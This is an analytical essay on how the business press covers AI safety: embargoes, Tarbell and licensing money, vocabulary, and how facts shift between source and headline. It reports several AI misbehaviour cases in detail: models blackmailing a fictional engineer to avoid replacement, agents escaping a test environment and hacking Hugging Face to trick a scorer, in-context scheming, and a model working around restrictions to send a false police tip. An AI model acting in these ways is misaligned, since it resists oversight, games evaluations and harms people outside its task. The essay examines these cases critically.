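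Reporters have a further reason to rely on the company when they cover safety, because nobody outside can inspect a model before its release unless the developer allows it. The company's staff ran the tests and know what went wrong. Outside evaluators can sometimes check, but they complain that developers don't give them enough time, according to an editor interviewed in NPR's *For reporters covering AI, keeping up with story is both tough* (2026). Huo Jingnan, a reporter on the editor's team, also heard from researchers that test results are a poor guide to how a model will behave in situations the tests didn't cover. So even a well-informed outsider may have little to say on launch day.

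Embargoes make this worse. Under an embargo, a company gives journalists an announcement early, and they agree not to publish before a set time. The material may include the system card, the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and known risks. The extra time to read a long technical document helps reporters be accurate. But independent specialists usually haven't seen the document, and the reporter may have promised not to show it to them. The first article then relies on the developer's account of its own tests. By the time an outside researcher finds a weakness in those tests, most newsrooms are covering other stories.

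An exclusive goes further, since a company lets in one outlet and keeps the others out. In a memo to staff about its AI coverage, TIME (2026) says that its August cover story on OpenAI drew on "unprecedented access inside the company" and that its March cover story on Anthropic was also based on reporting from inside. Breaker, a newsletter about the media business, reported that one of the March story's writers spent three days at Anthropic's headquarters interviewing executives, engineers and safety leaders, and thought that the article championed the company. TIME's editors describe their approach as "access and accountability", and they may well manage both, but a magazine that hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism.

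Suppose the company Ellen Marsh left offers one newspaper two days with the team that runs its automated safety tools, for an article to appear on launch morning. The reporter could learn a lot about whether three weeks of checks are enough, perhaps more than anyone else outside the company knows. But Marsh no longer has access to the model, and most other people the reporter could call would be guessing. Even if the article were accurate and sceptical, almost everything in it about the model's safety would come from the company.

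Former employees like Marsh are the main exception. In the study by Vicsek and colleagues, 18 of the 32 articles that cited a former employee (56%) emphasised costs, compared with 30% of articles that cited someone currently at a company. Resignations such as Jacob Coxon's from Anthropic in September 2026 matter to reporters partly because someone who has just left can describe what happened inside without the company's permission. However, former employees' knowledge goes out of date, and they have their own reasons for speaking.

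No study seems to have measured how much embargoes or exclusives change the content of articles about AI safety. The argument above is about incentives, which good reporters often resist.

### Money from the AI safety movement

Donors who worry about AI risk pay for some of the journalism about it, mainly through the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Tarbell, which launched in 2022, places journalists in newsrooms on year-long fellowships, gives grants for individual stories and publishes Transformer, which it wants "key decision-makers" to read. Its fellows have worked at newsrooms including Bloomberg, TIME, The Verge and the Los Angeles Times, though of these only Bloomberg belongs to the business press.

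The funding became a public dispute in late 2025. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), a Semafor article, describes an NBC News story about OpenAI's legal threats against nonprofits that had criticised it. OpenAI complained privately to NBC that Tarbell was paying the story's author, but did not object to the facts in the story. One of the groups in the story, the Future of Life Institute, was also a Tarbell donor. NBC then quietly added a disclosure to the article.

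Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, told Tani, "We maintain a strict firewall between our funding and our fellows' editorial output." He said Tarbell never directs coverage, assignments or angles, and that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting rather than respond to its findings. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and The Verge's parent company said the fellows work under the outlets' own editors. Coefficient Giving, a major donor to Tarbell, said it has no say in coverage. Coefficient, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, manages the giving of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its communications director had previously been the executive editor of TIME.

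Tani thought the fellows had produced real scoops, including some positive stories about AI and some critical of Anthropic, but that editors should hesitate to accept reporters paid by a group with a point of view. Semafor itself had briefly taken a fellow and ended the arrangement before publishing any of the fellow's work. A leading specialist in the ethics of nonprofit media declined to give Tani an opinion because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

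The sums have since grown. Amuse on X's *Who Paid the Journalists Who Demanded Jensen Huang Resign?*, a hostile newsletter from November 2026, cites a public index of grants. The index lists awards from Coefficient Giving to Tarbell of about $1 million in 2023, $5.3 million across 2024 and 2025, and $16.8 million in February 2026. Tarbell had 24 fellows by then, and its recruitment materials offered most of them $60,000 to $80,000 a year. In October it announced a $10 million grant programme for newsrooms, and according to Freedom Bunker's *Follow The Money* (2026), the first two grants, totalling $730,000, went to NPR.

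Tarbell's rules bar donations from frontier labs but not from people who have invested in one, and two of its funders, Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. That complicates the idea that safety money and company money are on opposing sides. Moskovitz and Tuna have moved an Anthropic stake estimated at $500 million into a nonprofit, so they may not gain personally if Anthropic does well. Critics reply that the rules Anthropic wants would hurt its competitors, whoever holds the shares.

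#### The attack on TIME

In September 2026, TIME published a cover story, "The AI Tipping Point", about AI systems that begin to improve themselves. The conservative site Townhall (2026) attacked it as "AI doomerism", a usually dismissive label for the view that AI may well cause a catastrophe. Townhall said two of the three authors, Harry Booth and Billy Perrigo, were affiliated with Tarbell and that TIME had reportedly not told readers.

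TIME should probably have disclosed any recent Tarbell funding of its authors, since readers would want to know. But Townhall based much of its case on social media posts, printed no reply from TIME, and didn't distinguish reporters Tarbell was paying at the time from those it had once supported. That difference matters for Booth, who joined TIME in 2024. Two weeks before the cover appeared, the magazine had announced that he was becoming a staff writer. Townhall also conceded that the money didn't necessarily make the concerns about AI unfounded. To judge whether self-improving AI is dangerous, readers still have to look at the arguments in the story.

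#### Does choosing the reporter change the story?

The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile piece about Tarbell, argues that "you never have to editorialize a reporter's copy" if you can choose which reporters to fund. It grants that there is no known evidence of orders to reporters, but says Tarbell exercises power earlier, when a panel of judges scores the applications and Tarbell's staff settle disagreements about who gets the money.

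The critics' best argument is that Tarbell's funding influences what newsrooms cover, which a firewall doesn't prevent. A newsroom that gets a free AI reporter will probably publish more about AI, and the choice of applicants will affect which parts of the subject it covers. According to Amuse on X, Tarbell's published criteria favour stories that reach decision-makers and count "catalyzing policy change" as a measure of success. Tarbell presumably intends to influence the agenda, but that doesn't mean the articles are slanted. Without the Tarbell fellow, the newsroom might have run fewer stories about AI, or more that came straight from company press releases.

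Critics offer weak evidence of a slant. Amuse on X points out that on 10 November 2026, four Tarbell fellows at four outlets published articles about the controversy over Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia. But the story had been running since late October, when six New York Times reporters, none of whom Tarbell funded, broke it. If two dozen people write about AI for a living, four of them can cover one of the month's biggest AI stories on the same day without coordinating.

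Researchers could use the judging process to run a much better test, comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one to see whether their later articles differed in subject, sources or tone. Nobody seems to have done this.

### Money from AI companies

AI companies also pay publishers, including those of several major business outlets. OpenAI announced content agreements with Axel Springer, the owner of Business Insider, in December 2023, with the Financial Times in April 2024, and with News Corp, the owner of the Wall Street Journal, in May 2024. The agreements let ChatGPT use the publishers' journalism in its answers, with credit to the source. The companies have not published the full contracts. The Journal reported at the time that the News Corp deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for using OpenAI's technology.

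That is roughly $50 million a year for one publisher, more than twice what Coefficient Giving awarded Tarbell in total between 2023 and February 2026. Licensing income, however, goes to the parent company, where it makes up well under 1% of News Corp's revenue, and a reporter on the AI beat may never think about it. A Tarbell fellowship is much smaller, but it is more closely tied to the coverage because it pays one particular reporter's salary.

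TIME has more ties to the AI industry than its critics mentioned. It signed its own content agreement with OpenAI in 2024. Marc Benioff, who bought the magazine with his wife in 2018, runs the software company Salesforce, which has invested in Anthropic. TIME is also building a business in AI events, and in its August memo it announced a new leadership forum in Washington for 2027. Such events are worth more if the heads of the AI companies attend, and TIME's reporters cover those same people. The New York Times has the opposite conflict, because it sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023.

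Publishers mostly deal with these conflicts by printing a disclosure. The Wall Street Journal's articles on OpenAI often carry one about News Corp's agreement with the company, and stories funded by a Tarbell grant carry one too. A disclosure covers the outlet's link to the company or funder it names. It usually leaves out that a reporter and the independent expert quoted in the article get money from the same foundation, as Amuse on X complains. Disclosure also depends on somebody noticing the conflict, as OpenAI did in NBC's case.

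Undisclosed payments can be a problem in the business press even when AI isn't involved. Pew Research Center's *Forbes fires top editor over secret payment* describes how Forbes fired its top editor for failing to disclose $6 million from the founder of a company that does business with the publication. In a 2025 survey by the same centre, 55% of Americans said that corporations and financial interests influence news organisations a great deal. A disclosure may therefore confirm many readers' suspicions as easily as it reassures them.

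No published study appears to show that either kind of money has changed coverage of AI safety. The effect of licensing would be fairly simple to test because the agreements began on known dates. Researchers could check whether the Journal's articles about OpenAI became more favourable after May 2024, compared with its articles about Anthropic or Google and with articles about OpenAI in newspapers that had no deal. Those other newspapers would be essential to the comparison because OpenAI gave reporters many other reasons to change their tone during those years.

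### What readers click on

Editors may print frightening stories about AI simply because people read them. The evidence is mostly a few anecdotes, several of which appear in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, an essay by a critic of the coverage. In 2023 the Guardian journalist Steve Rose wrote on Twitter that a piece on worst-case scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as one on best-case scenarios. Ian Hogarth said that his Financial Times essay, "We must slow down the race to God-like AI", was the most-read story on the newspaper's site the day it appeared. Microsoft's chief technology officer said that a reporter's disturbing conversation with the company's Bing chatbot was among the most-read stories in the history of the New York Times.

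Of the three examples, only the Guardian one involves a comparison, and only between two articles, one frightening and one hopeful. The worst-case article's headline quoted a warning from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that all of humanity might drop dead at once. Perhaps an equally vivid best-case headline would have done well too. One article might also have had a better position on the homepage. Rose later deleted the post, so the figure is hard to check. The known cases are also a biased sample, since writers rarely report that an article about AI catastrophe drew few readers.

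A proper test would vary only the headline on the same story, as many news sites already do to see which version gets more clicks. That would separate the appeal of fear from the appeal of the subject, but it wouldn't show whether people read past the headline.

Events can also raise demand. The NPR editor said audience interest in AI coverage had grown after Coxon's resignation, and that his team responded partly with basic explanations of why people fear for humanity and which fears are exaggerated. He didn't think the interest had changed how NPR covers AI, though he is not the most neutral judge of that. Negative stories can also have a purpose besides attracting readers. Ryan Heath, who covered AI for Axios, told Freethink that congratulating a company on its technology doesn't hold anyone to account.

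Clicks may not matter much to the business press. In the Reuters Institute's interviews, the reporters who had to meet traffic targets worked for tabloids and online-only outlets. The Financial Times and the Wall Street Journal earn much of their income from subscriptions, so they need readers to keep paying but can publish some articles that few people open. Forbes and Business Insider publish far more that is free to read and probably face more pressure to attract clicks. Hogarth's frightening essay did well with Financial Times readers, but it is only one example, and such pieces may not usually do well.

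If editors simply followed the clicks, existential risk should also appear more often than it does. Allaham and colleagues found it in a little under 3% of the AI articles they collected. Its share of reading could be higher, though. If Rose's ratio of five to one held everywhere, which is very unlikely, articles on existential risk would make up about 12% of all reading about AI, even if editors had done nothing to encourage it.

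## How terms and findings change between the research and the headline

Checking whether a story is right requires comparing it with the document it describes to see which facts it preserves, which counting articles can't show. Vocabulary is worth checking first, because reporters and researchers often use the same word for different things, and this causes some of the errors.

### The words in print

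Business reporters often use "safety" in several senses in one article. Fortune's article on the May 2025 release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (Nolan, 2025), uses the word for a report on how the model behaved in tests, an outside evaluator's worries about deception, and "stricter safety protocols" that protect against theft and misuse of the model. Nolan explained each of these, so a careful reader could tell them apart.

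Fox Business wrongly reported in *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it* that the model's "concerning behavior" led Anthropic to adopt stricter protocols, which the company calls AI Safety Level 3. Level 3 addresses theft and weapons risks, as Fox Business noted in the article's last paragraph, but readers would naturally conclude that the blackmail in the headline had triggered an emergency measure. Axios separated the blackmail from the reasons for Level 3 in one sentence of *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025). It also reported that Anthropic considered the model powerful enough to need Level 3, but the company had told Fortune that it was being cautious and that the lower level might still be enough.

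Readers mostly see "alignment" as the adjective "misaligned", which then means little more than "badly behaved". Fortune wrote of "consistent misaligned behavior" in June 2025 and of "the most misaligned behavior" in August 2026. The shorthand does no harm in those stories, because the models were acting against their developers' intentions. It would do more harm in a story about a model that behaved well, because researchers want to know what a system is trying to do, and a model can behave perfectly in a test because it has detected the test. Ellen Marsh, the invented head of model testing, checked for this, and her job would make no sense if "aligned" just meant well behaved.

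"Guardrails" can refer to at least three things: training that makes a model refuse a request, separate software that blocks dangerous exchanges, and limits on what the model can reach. The difference mattered in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) had weakened the refusals and switched off the blocking software to measure the most the models could do. The agents defeated only the limits on network access, so a headline announcing that the guardrails had failed would have been wrong about the other two kinds. In *OpenAI models running benchmark breached AI platform Hugging Face*, from the Australian trade site iTnews, the guardrails were those on commercial models, which had hindered the defenders and led their analysts to switch to a Chinese model.

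"Rogue" has no agreed technical meaning, though people in the field generally use it for a system acting outside anyone's control. The German broadcaster DW attributed the word to OpenAI in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), but OpenAI's announcement doesn't contain it. The announcement described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving a test. Fortune also called the break-in a "rogue AI attack", without attributing the word to OpenAI. The word partly fits, because the agents had left the environment OpenAI built for them and nobody at the company noticed for a week. But a rogue employee has usually stopped doing the job, and these agents were still trying to pass the test OpenAI had given them.

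The only recent examples of "doomer" mentioned so far come from hostile commentators, such as Townhall in September 2026. The word doesn't appear in Fortune's articles on the blackmail tests or in its long August account of the break-in. "Doomer" describes a person rather than a claim, so it is nearly useless for reporting a disagreement. People who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and people who put it at 90% can both be called doomers, although they would probably want very different policies.

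### Governments change the names

In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new US name includes neither "safety" nor "security", although the Commerce Department told the center to concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

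The British institute kept working on accidents and loss of control after it changed its name, and in July 2025 it launched a fund for alignment research. But to specialists who use "security" only for deliberate attacks, the new name would suggest that it had stopped this work. A reporter who uses the correct name may therefore mislead readers about what the institute does. The renaming also affects article counts, because a keyword search for "AI safety" would find fewer stories even if reporters wrote about the two institutes as often as before.

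The US government's instruction in September 2026 to say "super intelligence" pushed the language the other way, towards a more dramatic term. Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for a system that would far outperform the best humans at nearly everything. That month, Axios put the phrase in quotation marks in a headline about US-China talks, which at least showed readers that the term was someone else's. By November, Voice of America, which the US government funds, had a headline about "human control of military SI", without quotation marks. The officials were discussing military decisions made with AI, but a reader who took "SI" literally might think that armies already had superintelligent machines.

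### What companies mean by safety

Much of the vocabulary comes from AI companies. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) examines 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, 25 from each, found by searching for words such as "harm", "trust" and "safety". The study codes what the documents discuss and how they discuss it.

They found that the companies described responsibility for safety as shared with users, governments and civil society, but were vague about accountability, meaning who must answer for harm after it happens. In one document, Google put companies on the front line of defence against bad actors and advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law. Anthropic wanted regulation to be "as surgical as possible". The companies also compared their model tests to nuclear power monitoring and aircraft flight tests. Those comparisons are rather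 flattering, because in both industries an outside regulator can refuse permission to operate.

De and colleagues interpreted texts rather than measuring anything, so other readers could reach different conclusions. They read the documents as exercises of corporate power, but when a company says governments share responsibility for safety, it may be avoiding blame or the claim may be true. Their search terms went well beyond "safety", so the study covers a range of related promises rather than the use of one word. They didn't examine news coverage, so the study doesn't show whether reporters repeat the companies' language.

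The title of OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face fits the pattern they describe: "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". OpenAI presents itself and the company its models broke into as partners, and calls the break-in a "security incident". Business reporters mostly ignored this wording and wrote that OpenAI's models had hacked another company.

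### The blackmail tests

Comparing a few stories with their sources can show how facts get lost, but not how often. The blackmail tests, the Hugging Face break-in and a false tip to the police all attracted attention because they were dramatic, and dramatic findings are probably easier to exaggerate than a new method for checking a model's arithmetic. Most of the business articles compared here also come from outlets with plenty of free content, such as Fortune, Axios and Fox Business. The Wall Street Journal, the Financial Times and Bloomberg may have covered the same events better or worse.

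The blackmail story began with the system card for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The instructions also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair, and did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the new system shared its values.

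Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model's only options were to blackmail the engineer or accept replacement. When milder methods were available, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, the model strongly preferred them. Anthropic concluded in the system card that this behaviour and the other concerns did not amount to a major new risk.

A month later, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reported similar tests on 16 models from several developers, with 100 runs for each model. In the main version, the researchers instructed the model to serve American interests. It then read emails showing that the company was moving away from that goal and would replace the model that day with a system that shared the new direction. In another version, the researchers gave the model no goal and kept only the threat of replacement. The table shows how often some of the models resorted to blackmail,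 with averages calculated from the published figures for all 16.

| Model | Conflicting goal and replacement | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 16 models | 62% | 33% |

When the researchers removed both the goal and the threat, no model blackmailed anyone. Blackmail rates varied widely between models, and a single instruction had a large effect on them. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 80% to zero when it no longer had a goal to defend.

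Fortune's headline was *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025), followed by the words "when their goals or existence is threatened". The 96% figure comes from the version of the experiment that combined both threats. When models faced only the threat of replacement, the highest rate was 86%. The article also makes a clearer mistake by giving DeepSeek-R1's 79% as the lowest rate, when seven of the 16 models scored lower, including one that scored zero. Readers could easily have concluded that every leading model blackmails people about four times in five.

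That mistake probably started with Anthropic's own presentation. The first results chart in its report shows five models, one from each of five developers, with rates between 79% and 96%. The chart of all 16 models comes much further down. A reporter working quickly from the top of the report would have seen 79% as the lowest rate.

The article was otherwise careful. Nolan quoted Anthropic's admission that it had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" and its description of an even more extreme test as "extremely contrived". The table below shows where the main conditions appear in three business articles.

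| Fact | Nolan, Fortune, May 2025 | Fox Business, May 2025 | Nolan, Fortune, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was a test | Summary and second paragraph | Second paragraph | Summary and second paragraph |
| How often | "In most of these scenarios", with no figure | 84%, in the third paragraph | Up to 96%, in the headline; wrong about the lowest rate |
| What the testers told the model | Second paragraph | Fourth paragraph | Mentions a conflicting goal, but not that testers had assigned it |
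| The testers had closed off other options | Third paragraph | Fifth paragraph | Summary and later quotations |
| Whom the model threatened | An engineer at a pretend company | "Its developers", in the headline | A fictional company's staff |

Nearly all the facts appeared somewhere in the articles, but they were mostly missing from the headlines and opening sentences, which are all that many people read. Fortune began its May article by saying that the model "often resorts to blackmail when threatened with being replaced", as if this happened in ordinary use. Fox Business opened by saying that the model had the ability to blackmail developers and "isn't afraid to use it".

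The victim's identity changed most. In the test, the model threatened an invented engineer at an invented company. Fox's headline replaced him with the system's "developers". The business desk of the Israeli news site Ynetnews went further with the headline *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators*, although the article mentioned the fictional company. Axios described the emails as fictional but said they were about the model's "creators". Anyone who read only these phrases could think that the model had threatened Anthropic's own staff. IBTimes UK included the word "test" in its headline, *New Claude Opus 4 Model 'Threatened to Expose Engineers' in Shutdown Test*, then opened the article with several sentences about machines that resist their makers.

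Other outlets made clear that the scenario was fictional by adding an adjective, without making the story dull. Quartz wrote of a "fictional supervisor". The trade site eWeek, in *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced*, wrote of a "fictional engineer" and "simulated blackmail attempts".

Retelling distorted the findings further. The investor site Stocktwits, in *Amazon-Backed Anthropic's AI Model Reportedly Blackmails Engineer Having An Affair* (Jain, 2025), told its readers that according to Business Insider the model "has survival instincts", though Anthropic had found no such thing. In May 2026, The Jerusalem Post reported misconduct in "as many as 96% of tested scenarios". The real figure was 96 runs out of 100 in one scenario, which the researchers had repeatedly adjusted to make blackmail more likely. A high rate across many different situations would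 have been much more alarming.

Caveats that were accurate when published can also become outdated. In June 2025, Anthropic knew of no case of this kind outside a test, and Fortune told readers that current models were not in a position to act out such scenarios. By summer 2026, Anthropic (2026) was citing a real example, in which an autonomous AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer open-source maintainer who had rejected its contribution, to pressure him into changing his mind. People who find the Fortune article today will still read the earlier reassurance.

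### Whether "blackmail" and "scheming" are fair words

Some researchers would object to the verb "blackmail" even in an accurate article. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews the case against anthropomorphic language, meaning words that give an AI system human thoughts, wishes or actions. The paper argues that grammar is part of the problem. In the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb presents ChatGPT as a speaker, and readers may then assume it has the beliefs and intentions that a speaker normally has. "Blackmail" implies much more than "says", because a blackmailer wants something and knows that the threat is wrong. If nobody has established that the system wants anything, a writer who uses the verb is assuming something still in dispute.

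The blackmail tests give this objection some support. Anthropic couldn't tell how much the threats came from anything like a desire to survive. Some models reasoned that shutting them down must be bad for the company because they had served it well. Others reasoned that the emails might not be trustworthy. The researchers also worried that putting an affair and a deadline together in a short set of emails made blackmail the obvious next step in the story, and that a system trained on human writing might follow the usual plot.

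The argument for "blackmail" is that it describes what happened. In the example Anthropic published, the model wrote to an executive that his wife and superiors would receive evidence of his affair if he went ahead with wiping it. The message ended, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential." "Blackmail" is the ordinary word for a threat like this attached to a demand. A neutral phrase, such as "produced text conditionally offering to withhold damaging information", is longer and easier to misunderstand. It would also obscure the risk to a company that gives such a system access to its email, because the executive would be in the same trouble whether or not the system had feelings about being switched off.

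Describing a system in human terms can also help people predict what it will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, which means treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals because that is the most effective way to predict and explain its behaviour. It works reasonably well in the blackmail experiments, where the models made no threats when they had nothing to gain from them. In a separate version, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, against 6.5% of those where it stated that it was being evaluated. This makes it harder to dismiss the blackmail as play-acting for an obvious test, although a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer.

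Verbs for actions seem easier to defend than words for feelings, because anyone can read a message and see whether it contained a threat. No one could check Fox's claim that the model "isn't afraid" or Stocktwits's claim of "survival instincts", and the articles would have lost no information by dropping them. Only experiments can settle whether such wording changes what readers believe.

"Scheming" is harder to judge because researchers use it as a technical term for an AI system that pursues a goal while hiding this from the people in charge. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, studied an early version of Claude Opus 4 and reported a higher rate of "in-context scheming" than in any model it had examined before. "In-context" limits the claim to what a model does with the goals and information it finds in a particular conversation. The result is therefore compatible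 with Anthropic's statement, in the system card that includes Apollo's result, that it found no evidence of coherent hidden goals.

Most of Apollo's tests instructed the model to pursue some goal no matter what. Anthropic attributed the results largely to a flaw in the early version, which was much too willing to follow harmful instructions. It believed the finished model behaved about as well as its other released models, but it had not rerun Apollo's tests, so readers had to rely on the company's own assessment.

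Nolan reported that Apollo had advised against releasing "an early version" of the model, and quoted the phrase "in-context scheming" without explaining it. Fox Business omitted the more important detail, that the system card limits Apollo's finding about strategic deception to the early version. It quoted the finding accurately but presented it as a description of Claude Opus 4, which turned a warning about a prototype into one about a product that customers could already buy.

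### The break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in posed a different problem for reporters because it was both part of a test and a real event. The agents were part of an internal OpenAI evaluation of hacking ability, but they attacked a real company and took real data.

In its first account, on 21 July 2026, OpenAI said that the models had gained internet access and broken into Hugging Face's systems to obtain the solutions to the test. The press largely repeated this explanation. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into machine learning company Hugging Face* reported that the aim was to find answers to a test problem, and the trade site ITPro reported OpenAI's version along with the conditions of the evaluation. In early August, Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) still described the agents as looking for places that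 "might contain answers".

That explanation changed on 26 August. OpenAI had let two outside organisations that study AI risk, METR and Redwood Research, examine records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding one another. They wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check whether they had found the answers honestly. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it.

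The most widely repeated mistake in this coverage came from the company, whose statement reporters passed on accurately. Correcting it required access to the agents' records, and for five weeks only OpenAI and the people it chose had that access.

Fortune openly corrected the record in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), telling readers that media accounts had commonly given the wrong motive. But its new explanation was slightly oversimplified. Forlini called the attack "an elaborate cover up", which normally means hiding something from people, whereas the agents were hiding their cheating from a scoring program. Redwood's summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. It also lists other reasons they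 gave for joining in, including finding solutions to particular tasks, so the July explanation was incomplete rather than simply false.

The investigators hedged their conclusion about motive more than Fortune did. They relied heavily on AI tools to read over a thousand very long transcripts, and they didn't see everything the agents had written. Those limits are a good reason to use the word "seemed", which a news story could easily keep.

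Fortune accurately reported that about 1,200 agents used a message board they were not supposed to have and that about 700 of them joined the attack, but it left out the total number of agents. METR put that at tens of thousands, so the attackers were probably no more than 3% or 4% of the total. That low percentage may not be reassuring, because most of the agents never found the message board, and more than half of those that did joined the attack.

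Which model was involved matters to a business that pays for one. OpenAI's announcement named GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could use, and an unreleased model. Forlini made clear that the unreleased prototype had led the effort, and Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. A story that named only GPT-5.6 Sol would have been accurate but would have seriously misled readers about its role.

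OpenAI had not published the instructions it gave the agents, so no article could report exactly what they were. Forlini told readers this, which was more useful than a guess. In the blackmail tests, the wording of the instructions explained a great deal.

#### Who was responsible

Calling a model "rogue" tends to put the blame on the machine. In July Fortune (2026) described OpenAI's models as "the culprits", but the same article reported that executives elsewhere in the industry were demanding more detail from OpenAI. Five days later Fortune ran the headline *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). After the technical report came out, Axios ran the headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and reported that a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June. These headlines place responsibility much more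 clearly than OpenAI's talk of partnership did.

In its first announcement, in July, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity "internally". The timeline in Forlini's August article shows that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and that OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and on 20 July it identified its agents as the attackers. The July sentence may be accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that OpenAI caught the problem first.

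Specialists also used language as dramatic as "rogue". One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the break-in "absolutely wild" and a major warning shot, possibly the last. OpenAI later adopted the phrase "warning shot". The trade press was the most restrained, with iTnews reporting that models running a benchmark had breached a platform. That headline is accurate, but readers unfamiliar with benchmarks might not have realized that anything unusual had happened.

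### The false police tip

The third case was much smaller. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use", a report on occasions when its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

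Fortune's headline, which began "After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip", described the event fairly and named the company responsible. "False" was a better choice than "fake" or "lying" because it describes the tip without making a claim about why the model sent it. The headline in Singapore's Business Times, which began "Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites", was also accurate and indicated that there had been more than one case. However, it presented Anthropic mainly as the source of the news, when the police were calling the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

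Anthropic's "minimal" describes the damage and the police's "unacceptable" describes the response, so the two don't contradict each other. Quoting only the company would have understated the case, while quoting only the police might have suggested that a murder inquiry had gone wrong.

The company's own phrase, "unintended model actions", is the vaguest description, since it could also cover a misplaced click. "Claude AI" doesn't specify the model, because Anthropic sells several under that name. Haiku 4.5 was one of the smaller ones and about a year old by then. A manager deciding whether to let a newer Claude model use the web would need to know whether it does the same thing, and couldn't tell from one incident with Haiku.

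## Experiments on what readers take from AI risk stories

Survey experiments can show how articles affect readers' views because researchers assign the articles at random. If a computer randomly splits 1,000 people between two articles, each group will contain about the same share of worriers, programmers and Financial Times subscribers, so the groups will differ systematically only in what they read. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the articles caused the difference. Comparing people who read a lot about AI catastrophe with people who don't can't show this, because the heavy readers were probably worried beforehand. Polls can't show it either, because nobody controls what respondents have read, and counts of coverage can't because they include no readers.

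*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of an audience at Harvard in March 2026, taken before and after a talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, based on the book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The audience had chosen to come, so they may have been unusually open to his argument. The survey had no random assignment and no comparison group that answered the same questions twice without hearing him, so it can't separate the effect of the talk from the effect of thinking about the subject and answering again.

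### One sentence or a whole article

The early experiments on AI stories found small effects or none. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, surveyed 1,936 American adults from a nationally representative panel in March 2020. Everyone read a definition of AI. One group also read a sentence that presented AI as social progress that could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. A second group read one that presented it as a Pandora's box that would disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences, and a fourth read neither.

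Participants then said whether they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. Average support for AI, on a scale from 0 to 4, was 2.59 after the progress sentence, 2.41 after the Pandora's box sentence, 2.55 after both and 2.50 after neither. Only the gap between the progress and Pandora's box groups was too large to attribute to chance, and it was small, at 0.17 of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). If you picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who read the progress sentence would be more supportive about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the sentences had no effect.

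The survey ran just as the pandemic was closing much of the United States. Because the pandemic presumably frightened all four groups about equally, their responses can still be compared with each other, though not with a poll from January.

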